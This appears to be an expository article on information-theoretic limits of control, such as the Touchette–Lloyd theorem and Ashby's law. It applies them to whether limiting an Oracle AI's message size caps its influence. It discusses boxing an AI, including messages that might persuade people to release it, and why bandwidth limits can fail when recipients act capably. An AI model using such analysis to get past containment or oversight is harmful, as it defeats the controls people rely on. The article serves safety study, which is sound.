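# Information-theoretic limits on control, and whether they cap how far an AI adviser can steer outcomes

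## Advice treated as a channel between an AI and the world

Information-theoretic limits on control are mathematical results that relate what a controller can achieve to how much information it has or can send. A controller is anything that acts on a system to bring it into some state, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, or a doctor treating a patient. The results use information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication over noisy lines, and they measure information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

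In the AI safety literature, an Oracle AI is one that acts in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom give this definition in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and argue that even this narrow design is hard to control. Its appeal is that the AI can affect the world only through its user. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) makes this point and lists ways to restrict the AI's output further, such as allowing only "yes" or "no". *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a "low-bandwidth Oracle", which must choose its reply from a list of permitted answers. To build the list, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to let the system out, and permit only shorter ones.

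Information-theoretic limits might also bound the influence of an AI that only gives answers to some number of bits. The bound could come from the size of its messages or from the information it has about the world, and theorems exist for both. Whether either one caps the AI's effect on the world depends on what the bits measure. Throughout, the adviser is the AI system, the recipient is the person or institution that reads its message and acts, and the advice channel is the whole route from message through action to outcome.

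### Measuring information

The entropy of a random quantity X, written H(X), is the uncertainty about X in bits. It is the sum of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)) over all possible values x, where p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. A toss of a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. If X has n equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ n bits.

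Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of an object, so a figure in bits means little without the distribution behind it. If a machine has eight equally likely faults, the fault distribution has 3 bits of entropy. If, according to the service log, one fault accounts for half of all breakdowns and the other seven share the rest equally, the distribution for the same machine has 2.40 bits.

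Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and a sensor reports its position wrongly 10% of the time. Before the reading there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the reader is 90% sure of the position, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the sensor carries 0.53 bits. It carries less than 0.9 bits, despite being right nine times in ten, because the reader doesn't know which readings are wrong. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces the subject with a noisy disk drive that flips a tenth of its bits, for which the arithmetic is the same. Because I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), a large value is no evidence about which quantity influences the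 other.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written D(P‖Q), measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. The order of the two distributions matters, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, but D(Q‖P) is infinite, because a single tail rules out the always-heads coin while no run of heads can completely rule out the fair one. In the valve example, a reading moves the reader's belief from 50/50 to 90/10, and the divergence of the new belief from the old one is again 0.53 bits, because mutual information is the average of this divergence over all possible readings.

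A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it can carry, over all ways of choosing its input. The valve sensor has a capacity of 0.53 bits per reading, which it reaches only when open and shut are equally likely. If the valve is open 90% of the time, the same sensor carries 0.21 bits, so a channel in actual use may carry well below its capacity.

Channel capacity is also a limit per use. MacKay calculates that about sixty repetitions over the 10% channel reduce the chance of misreading a bit to one in 10¹⁵, provided the errors are independent. A recipient who often misreads or doubts the adviser lowers the capacity of a single message, but an adviser who can keep repeating itself can make up for most of that loss.

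The last result is the data-processing inequality, which states that passing a signal through further steps cannot add information about its source. Formally, if A depends on X only through M, then I(X;A) ≤ I(X;M). For example, three independent readings from the valve sensor together carry 0.86 bits about the valve. Their majority vote, which is the best single guess anyone can make from them, is right 97% of the time but carries 0.82 bits. The other 0.04 bits are lost because the vote discards whether the three readings agreed. No processing of the vote alone can recover them, but a fourth reading of the valve could, because the result would then no longer depend on the valve only through the vote.

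### Acting blind and acting on a reading

Ear plugs muffle a drill and a lawnmower in the same way, while noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone to pick up the incoming sound and then play its inverse. Engineers call the ear plugs' method open-loop control, because it uses no information about the system's present state. The headphones use closed-loop control, in which the action depends on that information. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) defines the distinction using the mutual information I(X;C) between the system's state X and the controller's state C. Control is open-loop when I(X;C) = 0 and closed-loop when I(X;C) > 0. The paper's examples of open-loop control are a throttle and a hand brake.

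In their smallest example, the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't read the bit first, it can do nothing useful, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely whether or not it flips the bit. If it reads the bit and flips only the 1s, the system always ends at 0, and its entropy falls by one bit.

Open-loop control can reduce entropy even though the controller doesn't observe the system's state. A hand brake, for example, brings a car to rest from any speed, so a wide range of starting states ends up as one. Whether such an action reduces uncertainty depends on the mechanism it triggers. The Touchette–Lloyd inequality allows for this by bounding only the extra entropy reduction that a closed-loop controller achieves over the best open-loop one.

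### The model, and a machine with eight faults

A machine has broken down. It has eight modules, exactly one of them is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one. The adviser can see which. A technician, who cannot, reads the adviser's message and has time to replace one module. Five quantities describe the situation:

- X, the state of the world before the advice: which of the eight faults the machine has (3 bits).
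- O, the adviser's observation of X. In the basic version O shows the fault exactly.
- M, the message that the adviser sends.
- A, the recipient's action: which module the technician replaces.
- Y, the outcome: "works" if the technician replaced the faulty module, and otherwise the same fault as before.

Causal arrows run from X to O, O to M, M to A, and A to Y. Another runs directly from X to Y because what happens to the machine depends on what was wrong with it as well as on what the technician does. The joint probability is p(x) p(o|x) p(m|o) p(a|m) p(y|x,a).

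The missing arrows matter as much as the ones present. No arrow runs from O or M directly to Y, because the adviser cannot operate the machine itself, which is what "it only gives answers" means. No arrow runs from X to A either, so the technician learns about the fault only from the message. This second assumption is an idealisation, since real technicians can look at the machine themselves, and some of the bounds change when they do.

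Touchette and Lloyd start from a similar model, with a separate sensor and actuator, and then merge the two into one controller. Here the adviser does the sensing and the recipient does the acting. Keeping them separate leaves visible the message that passes between them, which is what a low-bandwidth design restricts.

The data-processing inequality gives I(X;A) ≤ I(X;M) ≤ I(X;O). The technician's choice of module cannot carry more information about the fault than the message does, and the message cannot carry more than the adviser's observations do. I(X;M) also cannot exceed log₂ of the number of possible messages. These bounds do not extend to the outcome Y, because Y also depends directly on X, so I(X;Y) can be large even when the advice is worthless. If nobody touches the machine, Y equals X and I(X;Y) is 3 bits. Deriving limits on outcomes from these limits on information requires a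 further theorem.

### Three meanings of "bits of influence"

When advice is treated as a channel, bits can measure three quantities. The first is how much the adviser knows about the world, I(X;O). The second is how much its message can carry, which is log₂ of the number of possible messages if the recipient reads them without error, and the capacity of the link if not. The third is how much the outcome changes. Four example advisers show that these quantities are only loosely connected. In each example, a technician follows the advice, and the entropy reduction is H(X) − H(Y).

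| Adviser | Bits known | Bits the message can carry | Entropy reduction | Chance that the machine works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the faulty module | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Names the module after the faulty one | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannot see the machine, always names module 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Sees the fault, may only say whether it is in modules 1–4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/4 |

(In the last row, the technician replaces the first module of whichever half the adviser indicates.) The second adviser has full knowledge and a wide enough channel, and the technician's choice tracks the fault perfectly, yet the machine never works and its state is as unpredictable as before. Anyone who overheard the advice would know exactly which fault remained. Touchette and Lloyd warn about this case, since an outcome is not controlled if it is certain only to someone who knows the controller's state.

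Bits known matter for claims about access, such as "it has never seen our network" or "it doesn't have the patient's file". "Known" means only that O is correlated with X and assumes nothing about understanding. This sort of ignorance limits how much better the advice can be than a fixed instruction given to everybody, but not what the fixed instruction itself can do.

Message size is the relevant quantity for claims about restricted formats, such as yes or no, a menu, or two hundred characters. It limits how many different responses the adviser can choose between. Touchette and Lloyd describe a closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop controllers, each applied to the cases that a particular reading picks out. The last row of the table works this way, with one blind action for each half of the machine. Two possible answers allow two such actions. The number of actions doesn't limit their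 size, since a "yes" may set off a thousand-step plan that the recipient had ready.

A high-capacity channel also does not guarantee fine control. Touchette and Lloyd measure control from a given starting state by the mutual information between the control and the final state. Later work on empowerment maximises a similar quantity. For a machine with a known fault, choosing among eight modules is a 3-bit choice, but it gives at most 1 bit of control because there are only two possible results, fixed or not fixed.

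People usually want to conclude that an adviser's effect on the world is small, which is a claim about the third quantity, the change in the outcome. This is also the hardest of the three to interpret. Entropy reduction ignores which outcome becomes certain. An adviser that got the technician to wreck the machine beyond repair every time would score 3 bits, the same as one that got it mended every time. The number also depends on how finely one describes the outcome. For continuous quantities, Touchette and Lloyd have to choose a resolution before the entropy of a perfectly controlled state makes sense. Recording an evenly spread temperature to a tenth of a degree instead of a whole degree adds 3.3 bits to its entropy without changing the room.

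KL divergence does reflect which outcomes become more likely, but it has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose that a technician working alone shuts down the whole plant on one visit in a thousand, and that an adviser that always sends the message "shut it down" makes this happen on every visit. The message never varies, so it carries no information. The KL divergence is log₂ 1000, or almost 10 bits, if the baseline is the technician working alone, but zero if the baseline is a technician who finds the same words on a card taped to the machine and obeys them.

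## The Touchette–Lloyd theorem and its proof

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem limits how much a controller can reduce a system's entropy. The reduction can be no larger than the most an uninformed action could achieve plus the amount of information the controller has about the system's starting state.

### Origins

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches the molecules of a gas and sorts the fast ones from the slow ones. This "demon" would create a temperature difference in a gas that began at an even temperature, lowering the gas's entropy without raising entropy anywhere else, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Touchette (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems*, traces the idea from Maxwell to Leo Szilard, who showed in 1929 that each bit of information the demon gathers lets it lower the entropy of the gas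 by at most one bit.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, published a similar limit for regulators in 1956, the law of requisite variety. A regulator R tries to keep some essential variables E, such as body temperature, steady against disturbances D. The variety V of each is the logarithm of the number of values it can take. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, the law reads

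V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where K is the variety that disappears without any regulation, through buffering. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances (3 bits), the regulator has two responses (1 bit) and nothing buffers the system. Then at least 2 bits of variety get through, which means at least four different outcomes. Ashby, in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), related the law to a theorem of Shannon's about how much noise a correction channel can remove.

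Ashby summed up his law as "only variety can destroy variety". Principia Cybernetica Web objects that variety can also fall by itself. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment because moving at random is usually enough to bring it somewhere better. Any limit of this kind therefore needs a term like K. In the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, that term is the open-loop baseline, but the theorem replaces the regulator's variety with mutual information. A regulator that picks one of a thousand responses at random has about 10 bits of variety but zero mutual information with the system's state.

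Touchette illustrates both terms with a railway signalman, an example adapted from Norbert Wiener. Several tracks lead to a junction that can connect only one of them at a time to the line beyond, and a train that arrives on an unconnected track crashes. If two tracks are used equally often, the signalman needs 1 bit of information per train to set the junction correctly. With eight equally used tracks, he needs 3 bits. If the tracks instead merge into one, every train gets through and he needs no information.

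Touchette and Lloyd turned this into a general theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They called feedback control "essentially a zero sum game", because each bit of information the controller gathers lets it lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could have without that information. They stated the result more carefully and proved it differently in their 2004 paper, where it is Theorem 10.

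### What the theorem states

Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, C the controller's state, which determines the action, and Y the system's state afterwards. (Touchette and Lloyd write X′ for Y.) The set of available actions is fixed, and so is the effect of each action on each state, which may be partly random. The theorem is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;C).

The left-hand side is the entropy reduction the controller achieves. I(X;C) is the information the controller has about the starting state. B is the open-loop baseline, the largest entropy reduction that any fixed action achieves over all starting distributions.

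B covers only fixed actions because choosing actions at random cannot help a blind controller. Touchette and Lloyd prove this from the fact that a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. For example, the position of a valve that is shut 90% of the time has 0.47 bits of entropy. Leaving the valve alone or always switching it to the other position keeps the entropy at 0.47 bits, but tossing a coin to decide whether to switch it raises the entropy to 1 bit.

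The baseline is easy to compute when every action is deterministic, meaning it always has the same effect on a given state. B is then log₂ of the largest number of states that a single action merges into one. An action that only rearranges the states merges none of them, so its baseline is zero. An action that merges eight states into one has a baseline of 3 bits, because it removes 3 bits of entropy when those eight states are equally likely. B is harder to compute when an action has random effects. But it can't be negative if the system has a finite number of states and stays within them, because a system equally likely to be in any of its states cannot become more uncertain.

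I(X;C) measures the correlation between the system's state and whatever the controller bases its choice on, so the information need not come from a fresh measurement. Touchette points out that a controller that calculates the system's present state from old data also counts as closed-loop.

### The proof

The proof in the 2004 paper relies on describing a closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop ones. For example, a doctor might prescribe one drug after a positive test and another after a negative test. The test affects which patients get each drug, but among those who test positive the doctor's control is open-loop, because they all get the same drug whatever is really wrong with them.

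In general, when the controller is in state c, the system's starting state has the distribution p(x|c), which Bayes' rule gives. The controller then takes the same action for every x in that distribution. This is open-loop control with p(x|c) as the starting distribution, so it cannot remove more entropy than B:

H(X|C=c) − H(Y|C=c) ≤ B.

This holds for every c. Averaging over the controller's states, each weighted by its probability, gives

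H(X|C) − H(Y|C) ≤ B.

H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows what state the controller was in. The theorem is about H(Y), the uncertainty for someone who doesn't. Conditioning cannot raise entropy on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|C), and therefore

H(Y) ≥ H(X|C) − B.

Subtracting both sides from H(X) reverses the inequality:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + B = I(X;C) + B,

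which is the theorem. (In the last lines of the printed proof, the baseline carries the label "closed", which is a misprint.)

Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 proof is more physical. They treat the system, the controller and the environment as a single closed system whose total entropy stays constant, then calculate how much of that entropy can move from one part to another. The later proof needs only the rules of probability and makes it easier to see when the bound is exact.

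### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The inequality is false if we compare a closed-loop controller with the best blind controller facing the same situation, although that is the natural comparison. If the machine's eight faults are equally likely, this baseline is what a technician with no advice can do about eight equally likely faults.

Suppose a computer holds a secret string of five binary digits, and a player enters a string. If it matches the secret one, the computer's string becomes 00000. If it doesn't, the computer replaces its string with one of the other 31 at random. If the secret string is equally likely to be any of four known strings, it has 2 bits of entropy. A player who sees it enters it correctly every time, so the final entropy is zero. This player has 2 bits of information and removes 2 bits of entropy.

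A blind player can do no better than to enter one of the four strings and be right a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, the result is a string drawn at random from 31. The final entropy is therefore 4.53 bits, an increase of 2.53 bits. If that were the baseline, the theorem would limit the sighted player's entropy reduction to −2.53 + 2 = −0.53 bits, but the sighted player actually reduces entropy by 2 bits.

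The proof shows what went wrong. Once the sighted player has seen the string, only one possibility is left, and a blind player could also enter the right answer if the secret string were always the same. That case has a different starting distribution from the original, and its entropy is zero both before and after the entry. Measured over all starting distributions, the baseline for this game is 0 bits. No fixed entry can reduce the entropy, because wrong guesses always end up spread evenly over the other 31 strings. The correct bound is therefore 0 + 2 = 2 bits, which the sighted player reaches.

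Touchette ran into the same problem with a particle in a box, and headed the example "a counterexample?". The particle is equally likely to be in any cell of the box. A controller learns which half it is in, then uses a piston to push it into the end cell of that half. If the controller used the piston on the wrong half, the particle could end up anywhere in the box. With 32 cells, the particle starts with 5 bits of entropy and finishes with 1, since it is in one end cell or the other. The controller has therefore removed 4 bits of entropy using one bit of information. A blind controller starting from the same even distribution removes only 1.60 bits, so adding the one bit of information would seem to give a bound of 2.60 bits. The same apparent violation occurs in any box with more than six cells. It disappears once the baseline includes the case in which the particle is known to be in the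 left half. In that case a blind controller can use the piston to reduce 16 possible cells to one, which removes 4 bits, and the bound becomes 5 bits.

The proof uses only the distributions p(x|c), so, as Touchette notes, the maximum for a particular controller and starting distribution can be restricted to that starting distribution and the distributions p(x|c) that the controller acts on. This can give a tighter bound, but it requires knowing what the controller infers from each reading, whereas the maximum over all distributions requires knowing only what the actions do.

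The theorem's open-loop baseline is a maximum over all starting distributions, as Touchette's thesis and the 2004 paper both state. Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 letter defines it only as "the maximum entropy decrease that can be obtained by open-loop control", which is easy to read as the maximum for the distribution at hand. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, restate the theorem without the clarification, so anyone who relies on their review or the letter could easily use the wrong baseline.

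### When the bound is exact

The steps of the proof can be rearranged into an equation that holds for every controller:

H(X) − H(Y) = I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(Y|C)] − I(Y;C).

The bracket is the average entropy reduction the actions achieve in the cases where the controller uses them, and it is at most B. The last term is the information the controller's state still carries about the outcome, and it is never negative. So the controller reaches the bound exactly when the outcome is independent of the controller's state and every action used removes the full B bits from the cases it is applied to.

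Touchette and Lloyd prove a special case. If every action removes the same amount of entropy whether the controller takes it blindly or in response to a reading, then the controller is optimal if and only if I(Y;C) = 0.

The adviser that always names the module after the faulty one fails the second condition as badly as possible. For that adviser, the right-hand side of the equation is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0.

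### One bit and a noisy sensor

The simplest test of the theorem is a single bit that a controller can either flip or leave alone. Touchette and Lloyd call this a controlled-NOT, after the logic gate that flips one bit when another is 1. Flipping a bit doesn't merge its two states, so B = 0 and the entropy reduction cannot exceed I(X;C).

Suppose the system is a valve that should end up shut. The controller reads a sensor and switches the valve whenever the reading is "open". A perfect sensor gives the controller H(X) bits of information about the valve's initial state X, and the controller removes all H(X) bits of entropy. The bound therefore holds with equality, whatever the probability that the valve starts open.

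If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the valve ends up open 10% of the time, because each wrong reading leaves it in the wrong position. The final entropy is 0.47 bits, whatever the starting distribution. If the valve was equally likely to start open or shut, its entropy has fallen by 0.53 bits. The sensor carries 0.53 bits of information, so the bound is exact again. The reading tells nobody anything about the final position in this case, since an "open" reading and a "shut" reading are equally likely to be wrong. (Touchette's thesis reports that the two are correlated here. The 2004 paper has the correct result.)

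If the valve instead starts off shut 90% of the time, the same sensor carries 0.21 bits, but the controller achieves nothing. The valve is still shut 90% of the time afterwards. With a sensor that is wrong 20% of the time, the controller makes matters worse, leaving the valve open 20% of the time instead of 10%. In both cases the controller relies too heavily on the sensor, because many of the "open" readings are false alarms when the valve is nearly always shut.

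Errors in carrying out an action can reduce performance without lowering the bound, whereas errors in the sensor's reading lower both. Suppose the sensor is perfect but the mechanism leaves the valve in the wrong position 10% of the time. If the valve is equally likely to start open or shut, the entropy reduction is again 0.53 bits. But the controller now has a full bit of information, so the bound is 1 bit.

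### Correcting a temperature

Touchette and Lloyd's second example is a proportional controller, which measures how far a quantity is from its target and corrects it in proportion. Suppose a room's temperature is off target by an amount X, which has a normal distribution with variance P. The thermometer adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance N, and the controller can shift the temperature by any amount. Shifting a distribution doesn't change its entropy, so B is zero here too.

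The obvious policy is to subtract the whole reading. This removes the original error completely and puts the thermometer's error in its place, so the variance goes from P to N. The entropy reduction and the information are

H(X) − H(Y) = ½ log₂(P/N)

I(X;C) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

The reduction in entropy is always smaller than the information the thermometer carries, although the two are almost equal when the thermometer is very accurate. If the room and the thermometer both have a typical error of 2 degrees, the thermometer carries half a bit but the controller removes no entropy, because the room is still off by about 2 degrees afterwards.

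The controller can fix this by subtracting only a fraction of the reading, called the gain. It reaches the bound when the gain is P/(P+N), which is one half in this example. The room is then typically off by 1.41 degrees, and its entropy falls by exactly half a bit. With a thermometer whose typical error is 4 degrees, the right gain is one fifth, and subtracting the whole reading would double the room's error.

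When the controller subtracts the whole reading, high readings tend to leave the temperature too low, because a high reading is partly due to the thermometer's error. The reading therefore still carries information about the outcome, the I(Y;C) that the controller fails to use. A gain of P/(P+N) removes this correlation without giving the controller any more information.

Rounding doesn't cause this kind of waste. Touchette and Lloyd also consider a sensor that divides the range of an evenly spread quantity into equal cells and reports which cell the value is in. With eight cells, its report carries 3 bits, and a controller that moves the middle of the reported cell to the target removes exactly 3 bits of entropy.

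### Inferring information from an outcome

The theorem also works in reverse. If somebody observes an entropy reduction greater than B, the controller must have had at least the difference in information about the starting state:

I(X;C) ≥ H(X) − H(Y) − B.

A milder version of the guessing game shows how much this can miss. The computer draws one of the 32 five-digit binary strings, all equally likely, and the player enters a guess. A correct guess turns the computer's string into 00000, as before, but a wrong guess now leaves it unchanged. The player sees some of the digits and guesses 1 for each of the others.

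A fixed entry merges at most two strings, the one it matches and 00000, so B is 1 bit. A blind player removes the full bit when those two strings are the only possible ones and are equally likely. On the actual starting distribution, a blind player removes only 0.06 bits.

| Digits seen | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Information implied by the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
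| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Each digit a player sees gives them one bit of information. A player who sees four digits guesses right half the time and reduces the entropy to 2.83 bits. The theorem then implies that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, while the true figure is 4. For players who see three digits or fewer, the theorem doesn't show that they had any information.

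The table also shows that the limit of one extra bit of entropy reduction per bit of information applies to the total, not to each successive bit. A player who sees five digits instead of four has 1 more bit of information and removes 2.83 more bits of entropy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the player who sees four digits was far below the limit of 1 + 4 = 5 bits. A controller that has used its information poorly may gain a lot from one more bit.

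An observer can get a better estimate by recording the player's entries as well as the results and using H(Y|C) in place of H(Y), which raises the figure for the four-digit player from 1.17 to 3.06 bits. The observer can also test the player on different starting distributions. If the computer draws only strings that end in 1, the four-digit player always guesses right and removes all 4 bits, which implies at least 3 bits of information. If wrong guesses also scramble the string, as in the harsher game, the baseline falls to zero and the implied figure is 4 bits, which is exactly right. The theorem gives only a minimum, and how close it comes to the true value depends on the test, so a low figure from one set of outcomes is weak evidence that a controller knows little.

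The theorem covers a single round of observing and acting, and it measures success only by entropy. Touchette and Lloyd also derive a version for controllers that act continuously, stated in bits per unit of time. A limit on reaching a particular goal requires a different baseline.

### The cost in energy

In a physical system such as a gas, entropy reduction can be converted into work, so the theorem limits how much heat a controller can turn into work. According to Touchette and Lloyd, each bit of information adds at most kT ln 2 joules to what open-loop control could extract, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett showed that a demon working in cycles must use at least as much energy to erase each bit from its memory, so it doesn't violate the second law. Cao and Feito extend the analysis to controllers that measure and act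 repeatedly, for which only information not already contained in the earlier control actions reduces the entropy further. These thermodynamic results don't put a useful limit on advice. At room temperature kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing a message of 10,000 characters, at 8 bits each, takes a minimum of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, while lifting an apple by a metre takes about 1 joule. The recipient also supplies the energy for acting on the advice. The theorem itself holds whether or not the entropy is related to heat.

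## Applying the theorem to an adviser and a person who acts

The controller in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem both gathers information and chooses the action. An adviser gathers information and sends a message, but somebody else acts. The theorem still applies if the message M replaces the controller's state C and the recipient counts as part of the system the message acts on.

### Putting the message in the controller's place

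With this change, the joint probability of the starting state, the message and the outcome is

p(x,m,y) = p(x) p(m|x) p(y|x,m).

The factor p(m|x) describes the adviser: what it observes and how it chooses a message. The factor p(y|x,m) describes everything that happens after the message leaves the adviser, including how the recipient reads it, what they decide to do and how the world responds. If the recipient learns about the world only from the message, then

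p(y|x,m) = Σₐ p(a|m) p(y|x,a).

If they can also look for themselves, p(a|x,m) replaces p(a|m). In both cases the theorem becomes

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;M).

The baseline B is now the largest entropy reduction that any fixed message can achieve from any starting distribution. A fixed message, like a printed notice, stays the same whatever the state of the world.

Touchette and Lloyd assume a single controller with a noiseless link that matches each reading to one action. A person, however, may misread advice, ignore it or improve on it. The term p(y|x,m) now covers all of these responses, so the theorem applies even if the recipient is not obedient or sensible, as long as their way of responding stays the same. If a technician stops trusting the adviser after some bad advice, p(y|x,m) changes and B needs recalculating.

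The two upper limits on what a message can carry still apply:

I(X;M) ≤ min{I(X;O), log₂ N},

where O is the adviser's observation and N is the number of possible messages. The limit I(X;O) comes from the data-processing inequality. The limit log₂ N holds because a message can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, which is at most log₂ N. An adviser whose camera shows only which half of a machine is faulty has 1 bit to pass on, however long its messages are. If it sees the exact fault but must choose one of four replies, it can pass on 2 bits.

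The true figure can be lower than both limits, as with the majority vote of three valve readings.

### A technician who can't see the dial

To see what the bound means in practice, replace the machine's eight modules with a dial that has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The machine works only when the dial is at 0. A jolt has left the dial equally likely to be in any position, so its entropy is 3 bits. It sits behind a panel, where the technician can't see it but can turn it back by any number of positions from 0 to 7. (Turning it back one position from 0 brings it to 7.)

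Each of these eight turns is reversible, so it never brings two positions together, and the baseline is zero. The final entropy is therefore at least 3 − I(X;M) bits. If the adviser has four possible messages, I(X;M) is at most 2 bits, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

The adviser can reach this limit by saying which pair the dial is in: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7. The technician then turns it back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 positions respectively. The dial ends at 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the machine works half the time. Neither more computing power nor a cleverer code agreed with the technician beforehand would help the adviser.

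With three messages, the theorem's lower limit on the final entropy is 1.42 bits, but the best scheme leaves 1.56 bits because eight positions don't divide evenly into three groups. Touchette and Lloyd also require an even division in their result for a sensor with equal cells.

An unreliable link between the adviser and the technician tightens the limit. If the technician mishears one message in ten as one of the other three, the message as heard carries at most 1.37 bits about the dial. The theorem also applies to the message as heard, so at least 1.63 bits of uncertainty must remain.

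### A technician who can

Now take off the panel, and suppose that the technician sets the dial to whatever position the message names. The fixed message "set it to 0" brings all eight positions together, so the baseline is 3 bits. The bound becomes

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ 3 + I(X;M).

The dial's entropy can fall by at most 3 bits, so this limit doesn't rule out any outcome. An adviser that has never seen the machine can have the dial set to the same number every time, whether 0 or 5.

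The technician has the same eight reversible turns available as before, but now looks at the dial and picks the right turn for its position. To the adviser, the technician and the dial together behave like a single action that merges eight states into one. The 3 bits of information are still necessary, but the technician now supplies them.

Some technicians fall between these two cases because they have partial information about the dial's position. The table gives the smallest possible uncertainty about the final position, in bits. The technician first corrects the part of the error they can see, then follows any instruction in the message to turn the dial further.

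| What the technician can see | Baseline | No message | 1-bit message | 2-bit message | 3-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the position is odd or even | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| How far the dial is above 0 or 4, but not which | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The exact position | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bit the technician can see for themselves raises the baseline by one bit, so the theorem's limit on the adviser is weaker when the recipient is more capable.

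Many ordinary instructions work like "set it to 0". "Restore the factory settings" takes a phone from any one of a vast number of states to a single state, and the sender needs to know nothing about the phone. "Rebuild the server from last night's backup" does the same for a server, provided a competent engineer reads it. Organisations value staff who can carry out an order under conditions that the person giving it didn't foresee, and this ability makes B large.

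Refusing dangerous orders doesn't necessarily lower the baseline either. A technician who will set the dial only to 0 still has a baseline of 3 bits, because entropy doesn't depend on which position the dial ends up in.

The bound B + I(X;M) can also overstate what a message contributes, because it counts information that the recipient already had. Suppose the adviser tells the technician in the table's second row only that the dial is at an odd position. The message carries 1 bit, so the bound allows a reduction of 2 bits. But the technician could already see that the position was odd, so the actual reduction is still 1 bit, as it would be with no message.

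A more careful version treats the message and whatever the recipient observes, S, as the controller's combined information:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B_A + I(X;S) + I(X;M|S).

B_A is the baseline for fixed actions, I(X;S) is what the recipient can see without help, and I(X;M|S) is what the message adds. For the technician who hears that the dial is at an odd position, these are 0, 1 and 0 bits, which gives the exact answer. This version separates the recipient's tools from their knowledge and from the adviser's contribution. It doesn't restore the limit when the technician can see the exact position, because I(X;S) alone is then 3 bits.

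### Whose uncertainty, and about what

All these figures assume that the dial is equally likely to be in any position. Suppose that, according to the service log, half of all jolts leave it at 4, and the rest leave it in one of the other seven positions with equal probability. Anyone who has read the log starts with 2.40 bits of uncertainty instead of 3. If the technician can't see the dial and the adviser names one of the four pairs, the final uncertainty is 0.86 bits for someone who has read the log and 1 bit for someone who hasn't. The same advice therefore removes 1.54 bits of uncertainty for the first person and 2 bits for the second.

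The theorem holds for either distribution, as long as every term uses the same one. Only the distribution that matches how often the dial lands in each position predicts what happens over many repairs. The number of possible messages and the baseline don't depend on this choice, so a limit of B + log₂ N holds whichever distribution is right. A limit based on what the adviser can observe does depend on it, so an overseer with the wrong distribution may calculate the wrong I(X;O) even for a sensor they understand perfectly.

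A person's uncertainty can also fall without any change to the machine. The technician immediately learns something about the dial from the adviser's message, but the owner, who hasn't read it, is as uncertain as before. Touchette and Lloyd count only a fall in the owner's uncertainty as control.

The list of possible outcomes matters as much as their probabilities. The natural list for the machine has two outcomes, working and not working. If the dial is equally likely to be in any position, the machine works one time in eight, and the entropy is 0.54 bits. After the technician, who can't see the dial, gets the two-bit message, the machine works half the time, and the entropy is 1 bit. With this list, the advice increases the entropy even though it makes the machine four times as likely to work.

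The baseline changes too. Suppose the dial is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, so the machine is equally likely to work or not. Turning the dial back four positions brings it to 4 or 5, where the machine certainly doesn't work. This fixed action removes 1 bit of entropy, although it merges no two positions of the dial. With a baseline of 1 bit and only two outcomes, the theorem excludes nothing, even for the technician who can't see the dial, whereas it gave an exact limit when the same repair was described by dial positions.

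Describing outcomes in too much detail causes a different problem. If the outcome also includes the minute at which the technician finished, and every minute in an hour is equally likely, a perfect repair raises the entropy from 3 bits to 5.9. A limit in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless whoever claims it says which outcomes they distinguish.

### Limiting what an AI can find out

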